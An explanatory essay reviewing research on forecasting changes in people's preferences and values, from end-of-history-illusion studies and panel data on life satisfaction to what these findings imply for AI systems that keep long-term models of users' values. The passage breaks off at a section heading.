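# Can changes in human preferences be predicted? Forecasting errors, validation and ground truth for AI systems that model future values

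## What does it mean to predict a change in someone's values?

What people want changes over their lives. Strohmaier and Messerli's *Preference Change* (2023) gives the example of someone who wanted to be a firefighter as a child and now prefers to work as a tax accountant. What whole societies want also changes, at different speeds, and some later shift back.

Several fields study how well anyone can predict changes in a person's values. Psychologists compare the tastes people expect to have with the tastes they later have. Survey researchers track the values of populations over decades, and philosophers ask how a person should choose on behalf of a later self who will want different things. The question now has practical importance for AI developers because some AI systems record what a user wants and act on that record for months.

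### Preferences, tastes and values

In philosophy and economics, a preference is a ranking of one option against another, not a judgment that either is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as comparative in this sense and also as subjective, meaning that they belong to somebody. Many economists use the word as shorthand for a pattern of choices, while Strohmaier and Messerli take preferences to be mental states that cause choices. A forecaster can mostly set this disagreement aside, because on either view the evidence is people's choices and their answers to questions. For forecasting, a preference can therefore be defined as a ranking of options that a person shows in choices or answers. The answers matter because people also have preferences between things they never get to choose between, such as the prizes in a lottery.

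A taste is a preference about what one enjoys, such as food or music. Someone who tires of one brand of mustard and starts to like another has changed a taste, but probably not their values.

A value is a lasting standard by which a person judges what matters. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz designed a set of questions about values for the European Social Survey. His paper *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2023) describes values as beliefs about desirable goals that apply across situations and that people rank by importance. Honesty, for example, can matter at work, in sport and among friends, whereas an attitude usually concerns one object or situation. Schwartz's theory has ten basic values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Few people reject any of these outright, so a change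 in someone's values is mostly a change in how they rank them, for example in how much security they would give up for self-direction.

How researchers distinguish values from attitudes affects what they count as a change. Schwartz cites research on political scientist Ronald Inglehart's widely used four-item survey, in which people choose the most important goals for their country. When researchers replaced "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", the number of people classified as materialists changed substantially. The jobs item produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices item produced more when inflation was high. Forecasting these scores would therefore partly mean forecasting unemployment and inflation.

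Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, use "preference" more broadly to cover four layers that can conflict: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. The evidence they collect suggests that these layers change at very different rates. Hunger changes what a person finds desirable for an afternoon. Adolescence makes novelty and peers' approval more important for some years. In Inglehart's account, core values form under the conditions of early life, and a society's values change as newer generations replace older ones.

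Preferences also change for different reasons. A person may prefer fluoride toothpaste because she believes it prevents cavities, and drop it when she stops believing so, even though she still wants healthy teeth. Strohmaier and Messerli separate such cases from fundamental change, where someone comes to want something different and no new information explains it. Some economists doubt that fundamental change is common. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences, together with changes in prices and income, could account for addiction, fashion and the effects of marketing. To forecast a change like the one in the toothpaste example, a forecaster has to predict what the person will learn. If people also change fundamentally, even a complete list of what they will learn would not be enough.

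### What a forecast can be about

A forecast of value change can have any of three targets:

- what one person will later say or choose;
- how the average of a population will move;
- what a person would value with better information or after reflection.

One person's later answers are observable, because somebody can go back and ask. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, did this with 160 people over 13 weeks. At each of seven surveys the participants rated 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale, on subjects from food to risk, and predicted how they would rate them at the surveys still to come. They also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, listed six preferences that it might affect, and rated those six before and after. The researchers had complete ratings for 470 events that took place or were under way. After 17.5% of them, between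 two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points. (A before-and-after comparison of this kind cannot show on its own that the event caused the move.)

But collecting such observations takes deliberate effort, because ordinary conversations with an AI assistant contain no record of when a preference changed or why. To test AI models, Li and colleagues therefore simulated users whose preferences they had set in advance, and generated conversations from those preferences.

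A population's average is observable too, through surveys that repeat the same questions. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) uses the World Values Survey to trace 40 countries from about 1999 to 2023. It places each country, at each wave of the survey, on two axes, one running from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from a concern with survival to a concern with self-expression. The paper distinguishes "snapshot alignment", whether a language model places a society correctly at a recent date, from "change alignment", whether the model reproduces the direction and pace of the society's movement.

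A population's values can change without any individual changing their mind. If every generation keeps the values it grew up with, the average still moves as older people die and younger people with different values come of age. A forecast for a country is therefore not a forecast for any of its citizens.

Nobody can observe what a person would value with better information or after reflection, because the reflection never takes place in full. The philosopher Richard Arneson's version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires thorough deliberation with all the relevant information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. Asking someone again after a good briefing and a weekend to reflect would only show what they value after that much information and reflection. A critic could always object that another fact or another week would have changed the answer.

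Developers nevertheless already write instructions in these terms. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, accepts forms of reliance on the model that a person "would endorse on reflection". Whether such idealised preferences should override what people say they want is a separate dispute.

### Size and direction

Suppose two people rate the importance of tradition on a scale from 0 to 100, then rate it again ten years later. One person's rating rises by 10 points and the other's falls by 10. Directional change counts rises as positive and falls as negative, so the average directional change is (10 − 10) / 2 = 0. Absolute change ignores the sign, so the average absolute change is (10 + 10) / 2 = 10. A forecaster who predicted no change for either person would get the group's average exactly right but be wrong about each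 person by 10 points.

The two measures are useful for different things. A forecast that someone's answer will move by about ten points, with no direction, gives developers a reason to have an assistant ask again before acting on the old answer, but no way to adjust that answer. The human data in HorizonBench include a figure of this kind. Among ratings that moved by at least three points after an event, the average move was 3.64 points, regardless of direction.

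Movements can also cancel out over time. To measure how straight each country's path has been, Daryani and colleagues divide its net displacement (the straight-line distance on the map from its earliest position to its latest) by its total path length (the sum of the distances between its positions in consecutive surveys). The score is 1 for a country that has kept to one direction and close to 0 for a country that has moved away and come back. A country that has come back would look stable to someone who compared only its earliest and latest surveys.

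### Why an AI system would model future values

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with what people want or value. Most of its methods rely on a snapshot: they treat the preferences that people express at one time as if they would still hold whenever the system acts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a very common method, people compare a model's responses, and developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, a function that scores responses roughly as those people would. They then train the system to earn high scores. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, write the usual objective as

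$$\sum_{t} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where R is the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in the next state, and the sum runs over all time steps t. The same R applies at every step. Their own framework replaces it with a family of functions R<sub>θ</sub>, in which θ stands for the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The same action can then count as good in one month and bad in another.

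*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) considers it reasonable to treat preferences as static in systems that deal with a user over a fairly short time. This is much harder to defend for an assistant with a memory. Li and colleagues describe a user who enjoys Socratic discussion but prefers direct frameworks after becoming a chief executive, and never mentions the new preference. If the assistant keeps answering her in the Socratic style, it serves her badly even though it has correctly retrieved what she said.

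What such an assistant needs is a value model: a representation of what a person or group values, now or at a later date. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, keep this apart from the values themselves. In their simulations a user holds values V, the assistant stores a model M of them, and M changes at each step by the rule

$$M(t+1) = (1-\lambda)\,M(t) + \lambda\,V(t)$$

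where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the assistant adapts. Take λ = 0.1 and a user whose position on some scale jumps from 0 to 10 and stays there. The model stands at 1 after one update and at about 6.5 after ten. A higher λ shortens the lag but cannot remove it, since even at λ = 1 the model holds the values of one step ago. A rule like this only tracks the user. An estimate of what the user will value next year has to come from somewhere else.

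Recommender systems raise a similar problem. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a benchmark for personalised AI, draws on a million records of what real users engaged with, and analyses 1,554 histories, each following one user's interest in one category. In 77% of them the user kept coming back, which usually makes it safe to treat the interest as lasting. A sudden burst of activity is harder to interpret, because it may come from a passing need, curiosity about some event, or the start of a long-term interest. A system that has to decide which is making a small forecast about whether the interest will last.

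Some decisions have lasting effects, such as how to allocate donor kidneys. Researchers have proposed building people's moral preferences into AI for this purpose, and the standard approach is to collect those preferences once. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) instead questioned more than 400 people in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session contained 60 choices between two hypothetical patients, including six choices that were repeated in every session. On the repeated choices, participants departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the choice. For the participants with the least stable answers and decision patterns, models trained on their choices made more errors over time. Some of that instability is probably due to fatigue or inattention rather than a change in moral views. But the study covered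 at most two weeks, and an allocation policy might stay in force for years.

Even a perfect forecast of how someone's preferences will change would not settle whether a system should follow the earlier preferences or the later ones. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman, Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food.

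### Checking a forecast

Validating a value model means comparing its predictions with outcomes that were not used to produce them. The ground truth is the outcome that makes a prediction right or wrong. For a weather forecast, it is the rainfall measured the next day. For a forecast about one person, it is the person's later answer or choice, and for a population, it is the result of a later survey. Checking a ten-year forecast requires either waiting ten years or finding old data that already includes the outcome. A claim about what someone would value on reflection has no outcome to wait for, so any test of it has to use a measurable stand-in.

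A system that has to act now cannot wait ten years to see what a person will value, so the obvious remedy is to ask the person to predict it. One good reason to ask is that people seem to have access to their own minds that outsiders lack. They will also live with the result, and they have plenty of practice at such predictions. Read and van Leeuwen, in *Predicting Hunger* (1998), observe that people have to predict their own future preferences whenever they make a choice that will take effect later, such as buying food for the coming week.

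According to Read and van Leeuwen, the easiest way to predict one's future preferences is to start from one's current desires and adjust them for expected changes in circumstances. This works perfectly if tastes are stable, but a test of a value model cannot assume that they are. Psychologists have also reported an "end of history illusion", a tendency to expect less change in oneself over the next decade than people recall from the last. A value model fitted to what a person says today also starts from the present, so agreement between its prediction and the person's own forecast may only reflect that shared starting point.

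It seems better to treat the person's forecast as a second prediction of the same outcome, which researchers can score like any other. The study by Li and colleagues allows this test because participants forecast their own ratings and then gave the actual ratings some weeks later.

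## Do people underestimate how much they will change?

The best-known evidence that people underestimate how much they will change concerns ten-year periods, though the study did not follow anyone for ten years. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some predicted how they would answer in ten years, and others recalled how they would have answered ten years earlier. The researchers then compared each age group's predictions with the recollections of people ten years older. For example, they compared the predictions of 18-year-olds with the recollections of 28-year-olds, because both describe the years between 18 and 28. At every stage of adult life that the researchers could analyse, the younger group predicted less change than the older group remembered.

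Most participants came from the website of a French television programme about happiness, and about four in five were women. The gap appeared in both sexes.

### Personality, values and tastes

In the personality study, 7,519 people filled in a ten-item questionnaire on five broad traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness. They described themselves as they were, and then either as they had been or as they expected to be. The researchers measured absolute change and averaged it over the five traits. Older people both recalled and predicted less change than younger people, but the gap between predicted and recalled change was about the same at all ages.

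For values, 2,717 people rated the importance of ten items from Schwartz's inventory. The gap between predicted and reported change was largest here, with a standardised regression coefficient of 0.46 in absolute value, compared with 0.14 for personality. The gap narrowed with age, but the coefficient was still 0.34 among the oldest participants.

The study of preferences, which was mostly about tastes, asked a further 7,130 people to name their favourite kind of music, holiday, food and hobby, and their best friend. Reporters said whether each had been the same ten years earlier, and predictors said whether each would be the same in ten years. Predictors again expected fewer changes than reporters recalled, with a coefficient of 0.19 overall and 0.08 among the oldest.

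In the last experiment, some of the 170 people recruited online named their current favourite band and said how much they would pay today for a ticket to see it in ten years. The others named their favourite band from ten years earlier and said how much they would pay to see it in the coming week. The first group's average price was $129 and the second's was $80. Quoidbach and colleagues interpreted the 61% difference as evidence that people overpay for a future chance to enjoy a present taste because they expect the taste to last.

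They suggest two possible causes. People who think well of their present selves may dislike the idea of changing. People also find it hard to imagine in detail how their tastes or values will differ, and may mistake that difficulty for evidence that change is unlikely.

### Different people and fallible memories

None of these studies compared a person's forecast with the same person's later answers. Jarrett (2013) objected in *"The end of history illusion" illusion* that people reporting past change might be wrong about how much they had changed. The reports and forecasts also covered different decades. A 28-year-old who answered in 2011 was describing the years since 2001, while an 18-year-old was describing the years up to 2021. If the earlier decade changed people more, the older group could be right to report more change than the younger group predicted, and the younger group's predictions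 could also be right.

Matching 18-year-old predictors with 28-year-old reporters does have one advantage, because both groups describe the same decade of life. If people change less as they get older, they can be right to expect less change in their next decade than they had in their last. *Perceptions of Attitudinal Change* (Luke and Westberg, 2022) used a similar method for political attitudes but did not match by age. Students, who were 20 on average, recalled more change over the last five years than other students predicted for the next five, by 0.85 points on a seven-point scale of political ideology. Some of that difference may be accurate, since the years from 15 to 20 are probably more formative than the years from 20 to 25.

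Errors of memory could make the illusion look either larger or smaller than it is. People who have taken a training course sometimes remember their earlier skills as worse than they rated them at the time, which exaggerates the change. On politics, people often understate how much they have changed. Luke and Westberg cite a nine-year study whose participants reported very little change in their policy preferences. Urminsky, a researcher at the University of Chicago, also found that people understated both how much they had changed and how much they would change. If that is typical, the change people report is too small, and they underestimate future change by more than the gap between predicted and reported change suggests.

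Quoidbach and colleagues tried to settle the matter with a panel study, which questions the same people repeatedly. It had measured the personalities of 3,808 American adults in 1995–1996 and again in 2004–2006. The panel used a different questionnaire, so the researchers could not compare the scores directly. Instead they calculated how closely each pair of scores agreed, using an intraclass correlation, which equals 1 when the two sets of scores are identical and is lower when people have changed more. The results were:

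- 0.52 between the panel members' earlier and later scores;
- 0.51 between the reporters' present and recalled scores;
- 0.65 between the predictors' present and predicted scores.

Recalled change was therefore about as large as actual change, and predicted change was smaller. This makes it less likely that the reporters greatly exaggerated how much they had changed. But the close match between 0.52 and 0.51 may be partly luck. The samples differed in country and in the proportion of women. The panel members also answered on two occasions about a decade apart, whereas the reporters gave both sets of answers in one sitting. People answer a little inconsistently from one occasion to the next, which lowers the panel's figure even where nobody has changed.

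The comparison also covers only personality. For tastes, the researchers assumed that people remember simple facts, such as who their best friend was, better than how extraverted they were. This is plausible, though Jarrett points out that they cited no data for it. They also asked about favourite films, but left that question out of the main analysis because more than 200 people did not answer it. They took this as a sign that people find it hard to remember a favourite film from a decade ago. Including the question reduces the coefficient from 0.19 to 0.12. For values, where the gap was largest, they offered no separate check on memory.

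*Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2020) later listed the reliance on recall as a limitation of this research, and used a panel in which people had forecast their own life satisfaction.

### A best guess is not an expected distance

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a different objection soon after the paper appeared, one that would apply even if everyone's memory were perfect. He called the error "a somewhat subtle mistake, but a bad mistake". *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013), a post on a psychological statistics blog, explains the error with the example of someone who expects to become either more or less extraverted but cannot tell which.

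Suppose a woman rates the importance of tradition at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Over the next ten years her rating will change by an amount C, which follows a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10 points. She knows this distribution. A researcher asks her what her rating will be in ten years.

The single answer with the smallest expected squared error is her present rating plus the mean of C, which is 50 + 0 = 50. Since the distribution is symmetric, 50 also gives the smallest expected absolute error. So she says 50, and the researcher records a predicted change of zero. But the distance she should expect to move, in one direction or the other, is

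$$E|C| = 10\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 8 \text{ points.}$$

Suppose that 1,000 people in her position answer the same question. All predict no change, and ten years later their ratings have moved by about 8 points on average. Nobody could have made a better forecast from what they knew, yet the method used in the 2013 paper would measure an illusion of about 8 points.

The general rule is that

$$|E[C]| \le E|C|,$$

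and the two sides are equal only when the person is sure which way the change will go. The predictors' answers are closer to the left-hand side and the reporters' answers to the right-hand side. An expected trend does not remove the difference. If the average change is a rise of 3 points and the standard deviation is still 10, the best forecast is a rise of 3, while the expected distance is about 8.3.

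The real predictors did expect some change, as people often have some idea of what is coming. Someone about to enter a seminary, for example, may rightly expect tradition to matter more to her. If people can foresee half of the variance in their changes, their best forecasts will differ from their present ratings by about 5.6 points on average, while their actual later ratings will differ by about 8. Even the best possible forecasts would then predict about 30% less change than occurs. A shortfall is therefore evidence of an error only if it is larger than unforeseeable change alone would produce, and the 2013 data do not include that figure.

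The same problem affects the study of tastes. If someone thinks there is a 40% chance that her favourite food will be different in ten years, her best one-word answer is "same", but 40% of people like her will later report a difference. Participants answered on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", which let them express some doubt, but the researchers reduced it to two categories for clarity. On the original scale the coefficient was 0.06, about a third of the published 0.19. It was still statistically significant, but we would expect a drop of that size if much of the gap came from treating uncertain answers as definite.

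The panel comparison does not answer this objection. In the worked example, everyone's forecast equals their present score, so the agreement between the two would be 1. Agreement between present and later scores would be lower, so the forecasters would again appear to underestimate how much they will change.

Quoidbach and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and ran another version of the personality study with 1,163 people. It asked reporters how much they had "changed as a person over the last 10 years" and predictors how much they would change over the next ten. Someone who expects to move by 8 points but doesn't know in which direction can answer this question truthfully. Predictors still expected less change than reporters ten years older recalled.

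This is the paper's best reply to Ellenberg, but it has weaknesses. Some people may answer by picturing one future self and judging how different it is from their present self, in which case they are still reporting a best guess. "How much will you change as a person?" also has no natural unit, so the panel has no score to compare the answers with. The result again depends on the memories of the people reporting past change. The panel comparison helps with memory and the direct question helps with direction, but no single test in the paper deals with both.

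The blog post also reports that commenters on Ellenberg's site reanalysed the raw data, and that the effect largely disappeared in the data sets that allowed a correct analysis. These reanalyses are weak evidence that there is no effect, because they were informal and some of the data sets did not allow a correct analysis. The post concludes that any real effect is probably smaller and more fragile than the paper suggested.

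The concert experiment avoids the problem of direction because a sensible price depends on all the possible outcomes, not only the most likely one. Suppose a fan would pay $150 to see a band she still loves and $50 to see one she no longer loves. If she thinks she has a 60% chance of still loving the band, a ticket is worth 0.6 × 150 + 0.4 × 50 = $110 to her, ignoring the wait. Paying $150 would be a mistake even though she expects to still love the band. But the experiment's two groups were pricing different things. Jarrett notes that people looking back might know that the band's later albums were poor, or might already have seen it several times, while people looking ahead could hope for better albums. The prices were also hypothetical.

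If a user predicts that security will matter to her exactly as much in ten years as it does now, an AI assistant cannot tell whether she expects to stay the same or doesn't know which way she will change. The assistant could find out by asking her for a range, or for the chance that her answer will move by more than ten points.

### Culture and beliefs about ageing

Guo and Spina (2019), in *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, found the gap in British students but not in Chinese students in Macau. This suggests the gap may not come from a general feature of how people think about the future, which should produce it in most places. The table gives the averages for both groups. The first two rows are absolute changes between pairs of ratings, and the others are direct answers on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much).

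| What students judged | British: recalled | British: expected | Chinese: recalled | Chinese: expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality ratings, 10 years | 1.75 | 1.05 | 1.20 | 1.17 |
| Value ratings, 10 years | 1.61 | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.10 |
| Change in values, 10 years | 5.10 | 3.83 | 4.68 | 4.67 |
| Change as a person, 10 years | 5.69 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 4.75 |
| Change as a person, 1 year | 4.87 | 3.83 | 4.39 | 4.36 |

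In the first two rows, the British and Chinese students expected almost the same amount of change but differed in how much they recalled. Guo and Spina therefore suggest that Westerners may overestimate past change rather than underestimate future change, although they had no record of actual change to test this with. The direct questions support this suggestion less well, because the British students also expected less change than the Chinese students did, most clearly in their values.

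Guo and Spina propose that people judge how much they have changed partly by how distant a time feels. The British students felt further from their past selves than the Chinese students did (5.60 against 4.30 on a seven-point scale), but both groups felt about equally far from their future selves. Felt distance statistically accounted for part of the difference between the groups.

The students' age makes the ten-year results hard to interpret, because a 19-year-old looking back ten years is remembering being nine. The British students may have been right to recall more change than they expected. The Chinese students, who gave nearly equal answers for past and future change, were not necessarily better judges of themselves. The one-year version is more informative because 19 and 20 are similar ages, and the British students still recalled more change than they expected.

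The gap also appears outside Western countries. *We think we've changed more in the past than we will change* (Young, 2021) describes two comparisons of Japanese and American adults by the psychologists Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura. The first used existing data on about 5,000 middle-aged people and found the gap in both countries for life satisfaction, family relationships and work, though it was larger among the Americans. *Understanding Personality and Dynamic Life Stories Through a Cultural Lens* reports the second, which sampled 794 Japanese and 815 Americans. The Americans viewed their past selves more negatively, and those who did so tended to have higher self-esteem. People who felt they knew themselves well predicted less change, and this feeling was more common among the Americans.

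These links fit the idea that people are protecting a good opinion of themselves. Guo and Spina tested a related explanation by measuring how far students rated themselves above their peers, and found that this tendency did not account for the cultural difference. In a second survey of 282 students, Luke and Westberg first asked some of them about their past changes, but this reminder did not generally raise the amount of change they predicted. The students whose feelings toward Democratic and Republican voters differed most expected their views on social issues to change the least.

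People also have beliefs about how ageing normally changes people, and they apply these beliefs to themselves. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, Gutral, Cypryańska and Nezlek (2022) asked 140 students to rate themselves now and either ten years earlier or ten years later, this time measuring the direction of change. The students expected more change than they recalled on some traits and less on others. On a seven-point scale, they expected to become 1.06 points more dependable and self-disciplined but recalled a rise of only 0.24. The expected rise in calmness was 0.88 points, compared with a recalled rise of 0.10. For openness to new experiences, the expected rise was 0.26 and the recalled rise was 0.64. Their expectations roughly matched the findings of long-term studies, in which young adults tend to become more conscientious and emotionally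 stable.

In a second study, 70 students rated both themselves and people in general at nine stages of life. They expected to change in similar ways to other people, but more favorably. On a scale from 0 to 6, they expected openness to fall from 4.46 in the late twenties to 1.91 after 70 in other people, but only from 4.64 to 3.34 in themselves.

Beliefs of this kind give a forecaster a good reason to predict a score that differs from the present one. The forecaster may not know whether a particular person will become more or less conscientious, but if most people become more conscientious in their thirties, the best guess for a 25-year-old is a rise. Predicting no change in that case is an error, and Ellenberg's objection does not justify it.

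The direction of change people expect also depends on where they live. *Accelerated Psychosocial Aging* (Hong, 2017) compared 4,803 American and 974 Japanese adults aged 33 to 79 and found that the Japanese expected lower life satisfaction at an earlier age.

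## What happens when forecasts are checked against the same people later?

The direct way to check a forecast about a person is to ask that person the same question again later. Researchers have done this with students' personality and values for up to a year, and with adults' life satisfaction for five and nine years.

### Students' personality and values

*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) surveyed two groups of students twice, to compare the change each student predicted with the change that occurred and the change they later remembered. The first group was 155 college students from across the United States, surveyed in December 2013 and again a year later. The second was 203 students, surveyed in May 2016, as they were graduating, and again that September. Both groups were about 22 years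 old on average. In the first survey, the students rated themselves as they were, and then as they expected to be at the second survey. In the second, they rated themselves again and tried to recall their earlier answers.

The questions covered five personality traits and the importance of ten values from Schwartz's inventory. The second group also answered ten factual questions, such as how many of the world's tallest buildings are in the United States, and predicted how well they would do next time. Unlike the other measures, the quiz scores did not depend on how the students saw themselves.

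To combine the different scales, Molouki and colleagues expressed each gap as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. For absolute change, the average results were:

- predicted change was smaller than actual change (d = −0.72);
- remembered change was smaller than actual change (d = −0.51);
- predicted change was slightly smaller than remembered change (d = −0.18).

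The 2013 study of the end of history illusion could make only the last of these comparisons, which shows the smallest gap.

But Ellenberg's objection applies here too, because the students had to give a single rating for their future selves. The results also varied a lot between measures. The one exception to the pattern was a ten-item personality questionnaire, which people answered more consistently than the five-item one. In a separate sample, answers given two weeks apart correlated at 0.92 on the ten-item questionnaire and 0.80 on the five-item one. If some of the "actual change" on the other measures was only inconsistency in how people answer, we would expect the more consistent questionnaire to be the exception.

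The direction of the errors is stronger evidence. If people forecast well, those whose scores rise more than they expected should roughly offset those whose scores rise less, so the average forecast should match the average outcome. Uncertainty about direction and random inconsistency would not push the average to one side. Yet the students predicted more improvement than occurred (d = 0.22). The researchers defined improvement by asking 100 other people how they would feel about each change. On average, these people welcomed a rise in every trait and in all ten values except conformity.

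### Did the students overlook decline?

Over a year, personality ratings on the five-item measure, which ran from 0 to 100, fell for about half of the first group and rose for the other half. People whose ratings fell had made much larger forecasting errors than people whose ratings rose. Molouki and colleagues concluded that people specifically neglect the possibility of getting worse.

However, any optimistic forecast produces lopsided errors when people are sorted by outcome. These students predicted an average rise of 5.66 points, but their scores rose by an average of 0.33. The last row of the table shows what the errors would be if every student had predicted the group's average rise, with no special neglect of decline.

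| Average, in points | Ratings fell (78 students) | Ratings rose (77 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual change | −12.25 | +13.07 |
| Predicted change | +3.62 | +7.73 |
| Error | 15.87 | 5.34 |
| Error if everyone had predicted +5.66 | 17.91 | 7.41 |

The gap between the two groups' errors is 10.5 points in both of the last two rows. When the groups are equal in size, this gap is twice the average overestimate, however the individual forecasts are distributed. The uneven errors are therefore evidence that the students were too optimistic, but not that they had a separate tendency to overlook decline.

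The students had some idea of how their ratings would change, since those whose ratings later fell had predicted a smaller rise. (This may be partly because some students rated themselves unusually low the first time, expected to return to normal, and did.) But their forecasts were hardly more accurate than the no-change baseline, which is the forecast that everyone will answer later as they answer now. The root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses, is about 17 points for both when calculated from the published averages and test statistics. Subtracting the average optimism from every forecast would have reduced the students' error to about 16 points, so their optimism cancelled out most of the accuracy they would otherwise have gained over the baseline.

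For values, the published comparisons imply an average overestimate of about 0.28 points on a nine-point scale over the year, and about 0.14 points over the four months. These errors are small and a developer could easily correct for them, but data from two groups of students are weak evidence for how much to subtract.

In 2019, Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky published a one-year study that measured preferences in addition to personality and values. Participants again underestimated how much they would change and overestimated how much they would improve. They also remembered more improvement than had occurred, whereas recollections in the 2017 paper were unbiased on average. The first group of students in the 2017 paper had also shown this memory bias, and the two papers may draw on the same people, so it would be unwise to count them as independent confirmations.

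### Life satisfaction over five years

The longer studies asked people to forecast their life satisfaction, or how well they would judge their lives to be going overall. Life satisfaction depends partly on people's values, because they judge their lives by what matters to them at the time, but it is not itself a value.

The largest set of forecasts comes from a German household panel. Every year from 1991 to 2004, participants rated from 0 to 10 how satisfied they were with their lives and how satisfied they expected to be in five years. Schwandt (2015), in *Unmet Aspirations as an Explanation for the Age U-shape in Wellbeing*, matched 132,609 forecasts from 23,161 people to their ratings five years later.

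Young adults expected their lives to get better, but their satisfaction fell. An earlier version of the paper, *Unmet Aspirations as an Explanation for the Age U-shape in Human Wellbeing* (2013), reports that people in their twenties overestimated their future satisfaction by about 0.7 points. The error shrank steadily after age 30 and reached zero at about 55. After that, people underestimated their future satisfaction, by 0.31 points at age 68. The pattern was similar for men and women and in East and West Germany.

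The relationship between age and error was also stable over time. The pattern in the forecasts from 1991 to 1993 accounted for 89% of the variation in average error between ages in 1994–1997, and for 97% in 1998–2002. By 1998, when the last outcomes of the 1991–1993 forecasts were known, an analyst could have predicted quite well how wrong each age group's new forecasts would be.

Correcting an age group's average error improves predictions for individuals much less than predictions of the group's average. *Asymmetric affective forecasting errors and their correlation with subjective well-being* (Bertoni and Corazzini, 2018) analysed the same panel and found that individual errors had a standard deviation of 2 points. If errors among people in their twenties vary about as much, subtracting 0.7 from each of their forecasts would reduce the typical error only from about 2.1 points to 2.0.

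A small average error can hide large individual errors, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. In Schwandt's comparison of education levels, people with less schooling had smaller average errors than people with more, but their absolute errors were 0.23 points larger.

### Life satisfaction over nine years

Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, used three waves of an American panel, about nine years apart. They analysed 2,390 people aged 30 to 84 at the second wave. In that wave, participants rated their current lives and the lives they expected to have in ten years, from 0 (the worst possible) to 10 (the best). The third wave came about nine years later instead of ten, which probably matters little.

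People under 50 expected their lives to improve and people over 60 expected them to get worse, but average ratings barely changed. The mean was 7.91 at the first wave, 7.98 at the second and 7.94 at the third, and the change did not differ significantly between age groups. Even so, between the first and third waves, individual ratings rose for 35.6% of people, fell for 29.9% and were stable for the rest.

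Harris and Busseri also counted how many people had expected the right amount of change, ignoring its direction:

- 37.7% were accurate;
- 35.9% expected too little change;
- 26.4% expected too much.

The paper's abstract presents this as evidence against the end of history illusion, because most people were either accurate or expected too much change. That majority depends on including the accurate group. Among the people who got the amount wrong, 58% had expected too little change, and most of these had expected none. Someone who expected to rise by one point but fell by one point also counts as accurate. Quoidbach and colleagues took the opposite view in their 2020 paper on life satisfaction, and these percentages are consistent with either view.

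Expecting no change can also be a sensible best guess, as Ellenberg's argument implies, so the 35.9% were not necessarily all under an illusion. The different age groups' errors about the direction of change are harder to excuse. Older people's pessimism is especially informative because it rules out the simple explanation that everyone expects to improve.

### Is a person's forecast better than their present answer?

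In the American panel, present life satisfaction correlated at 0.52 with satisfaction nine years later, while people's own forecasts correlated with it at only 0.36. This suggests that an assistant that already has a user's present rating would gain little by also asking for a forecast. Uniform optimism does not explain the difference, because adding the same amount to everyone's forecast leaves the correlation unchanged.

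People's forecasts add little information about their later ratings beyond what their present ratings provide. Based on the correlations that Harris and Busseri report, present ratings alone account for 27.0% of the variation in later ratings, and adding forecasts raises this to 27.4%. When age is also included, the forecasts add a little under one percentage point. An assistant that used the present ratings and ignored the forecasts would have predicted later ratings almost as well.

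In the German data, forecasts and present satisfaction were closer in how well they predicted later satisfaction. Bertoni and Corazzini report a correlation of 0.45 between present satisfaction and satisfaction five years later. The spread of the forecast errors implies a correlation of roughly 0.42 between forecasts and outcomes. Here, too, the forecast predicted later satisfaction no better than the present answer did.

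One reason is that people base their forecasts heavily on the present. In the German panel, present satisfaction correlated more strongly with people's forecasts (0.68) than with their later satisfaction. People at the extremes were often wrong. Among those who rated their present satisfaction at 10, 57% were later less satisfied than they had forecast and 16% were more satisfied. Among those who rated it at 0, 18% were less satisfied than they had forecast and 64% were more satisfied.

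The no-change baseline makes a similar mistake. Suppose a woman rates her life at 10 when the average is 6.75. If present and later ratings correlate at 0.45 and vary equally widely, the best simple forecast for her is

$$6.75 + 0.45 \times (10 - 6.75) \approx 8.2.$$

A rating of 10 probably reflects an unusually good period, or a good day, as well as a good life, so her later rating may be lower even if her circumstances don't get worse. A system could adjust its forecast for this without knowing anything else about her, but it would need data on how other people's ratings had changed.

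People revise their forecasts after getting them wrong. Bertoni and Corazzini compared each person's answers in different years and found that people set their next forecast about 0.64 points lower after falling short of the last one than after meeting it. After exceeding a forecast, they set the next one about 0.47 points higher. These revisions may reflect present satisfaction rather than learning, because forecasts follow present satisfaction closely and people who have fallen short are often less satisfied when they make the next forecast.

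### What life satisfaction leaves out

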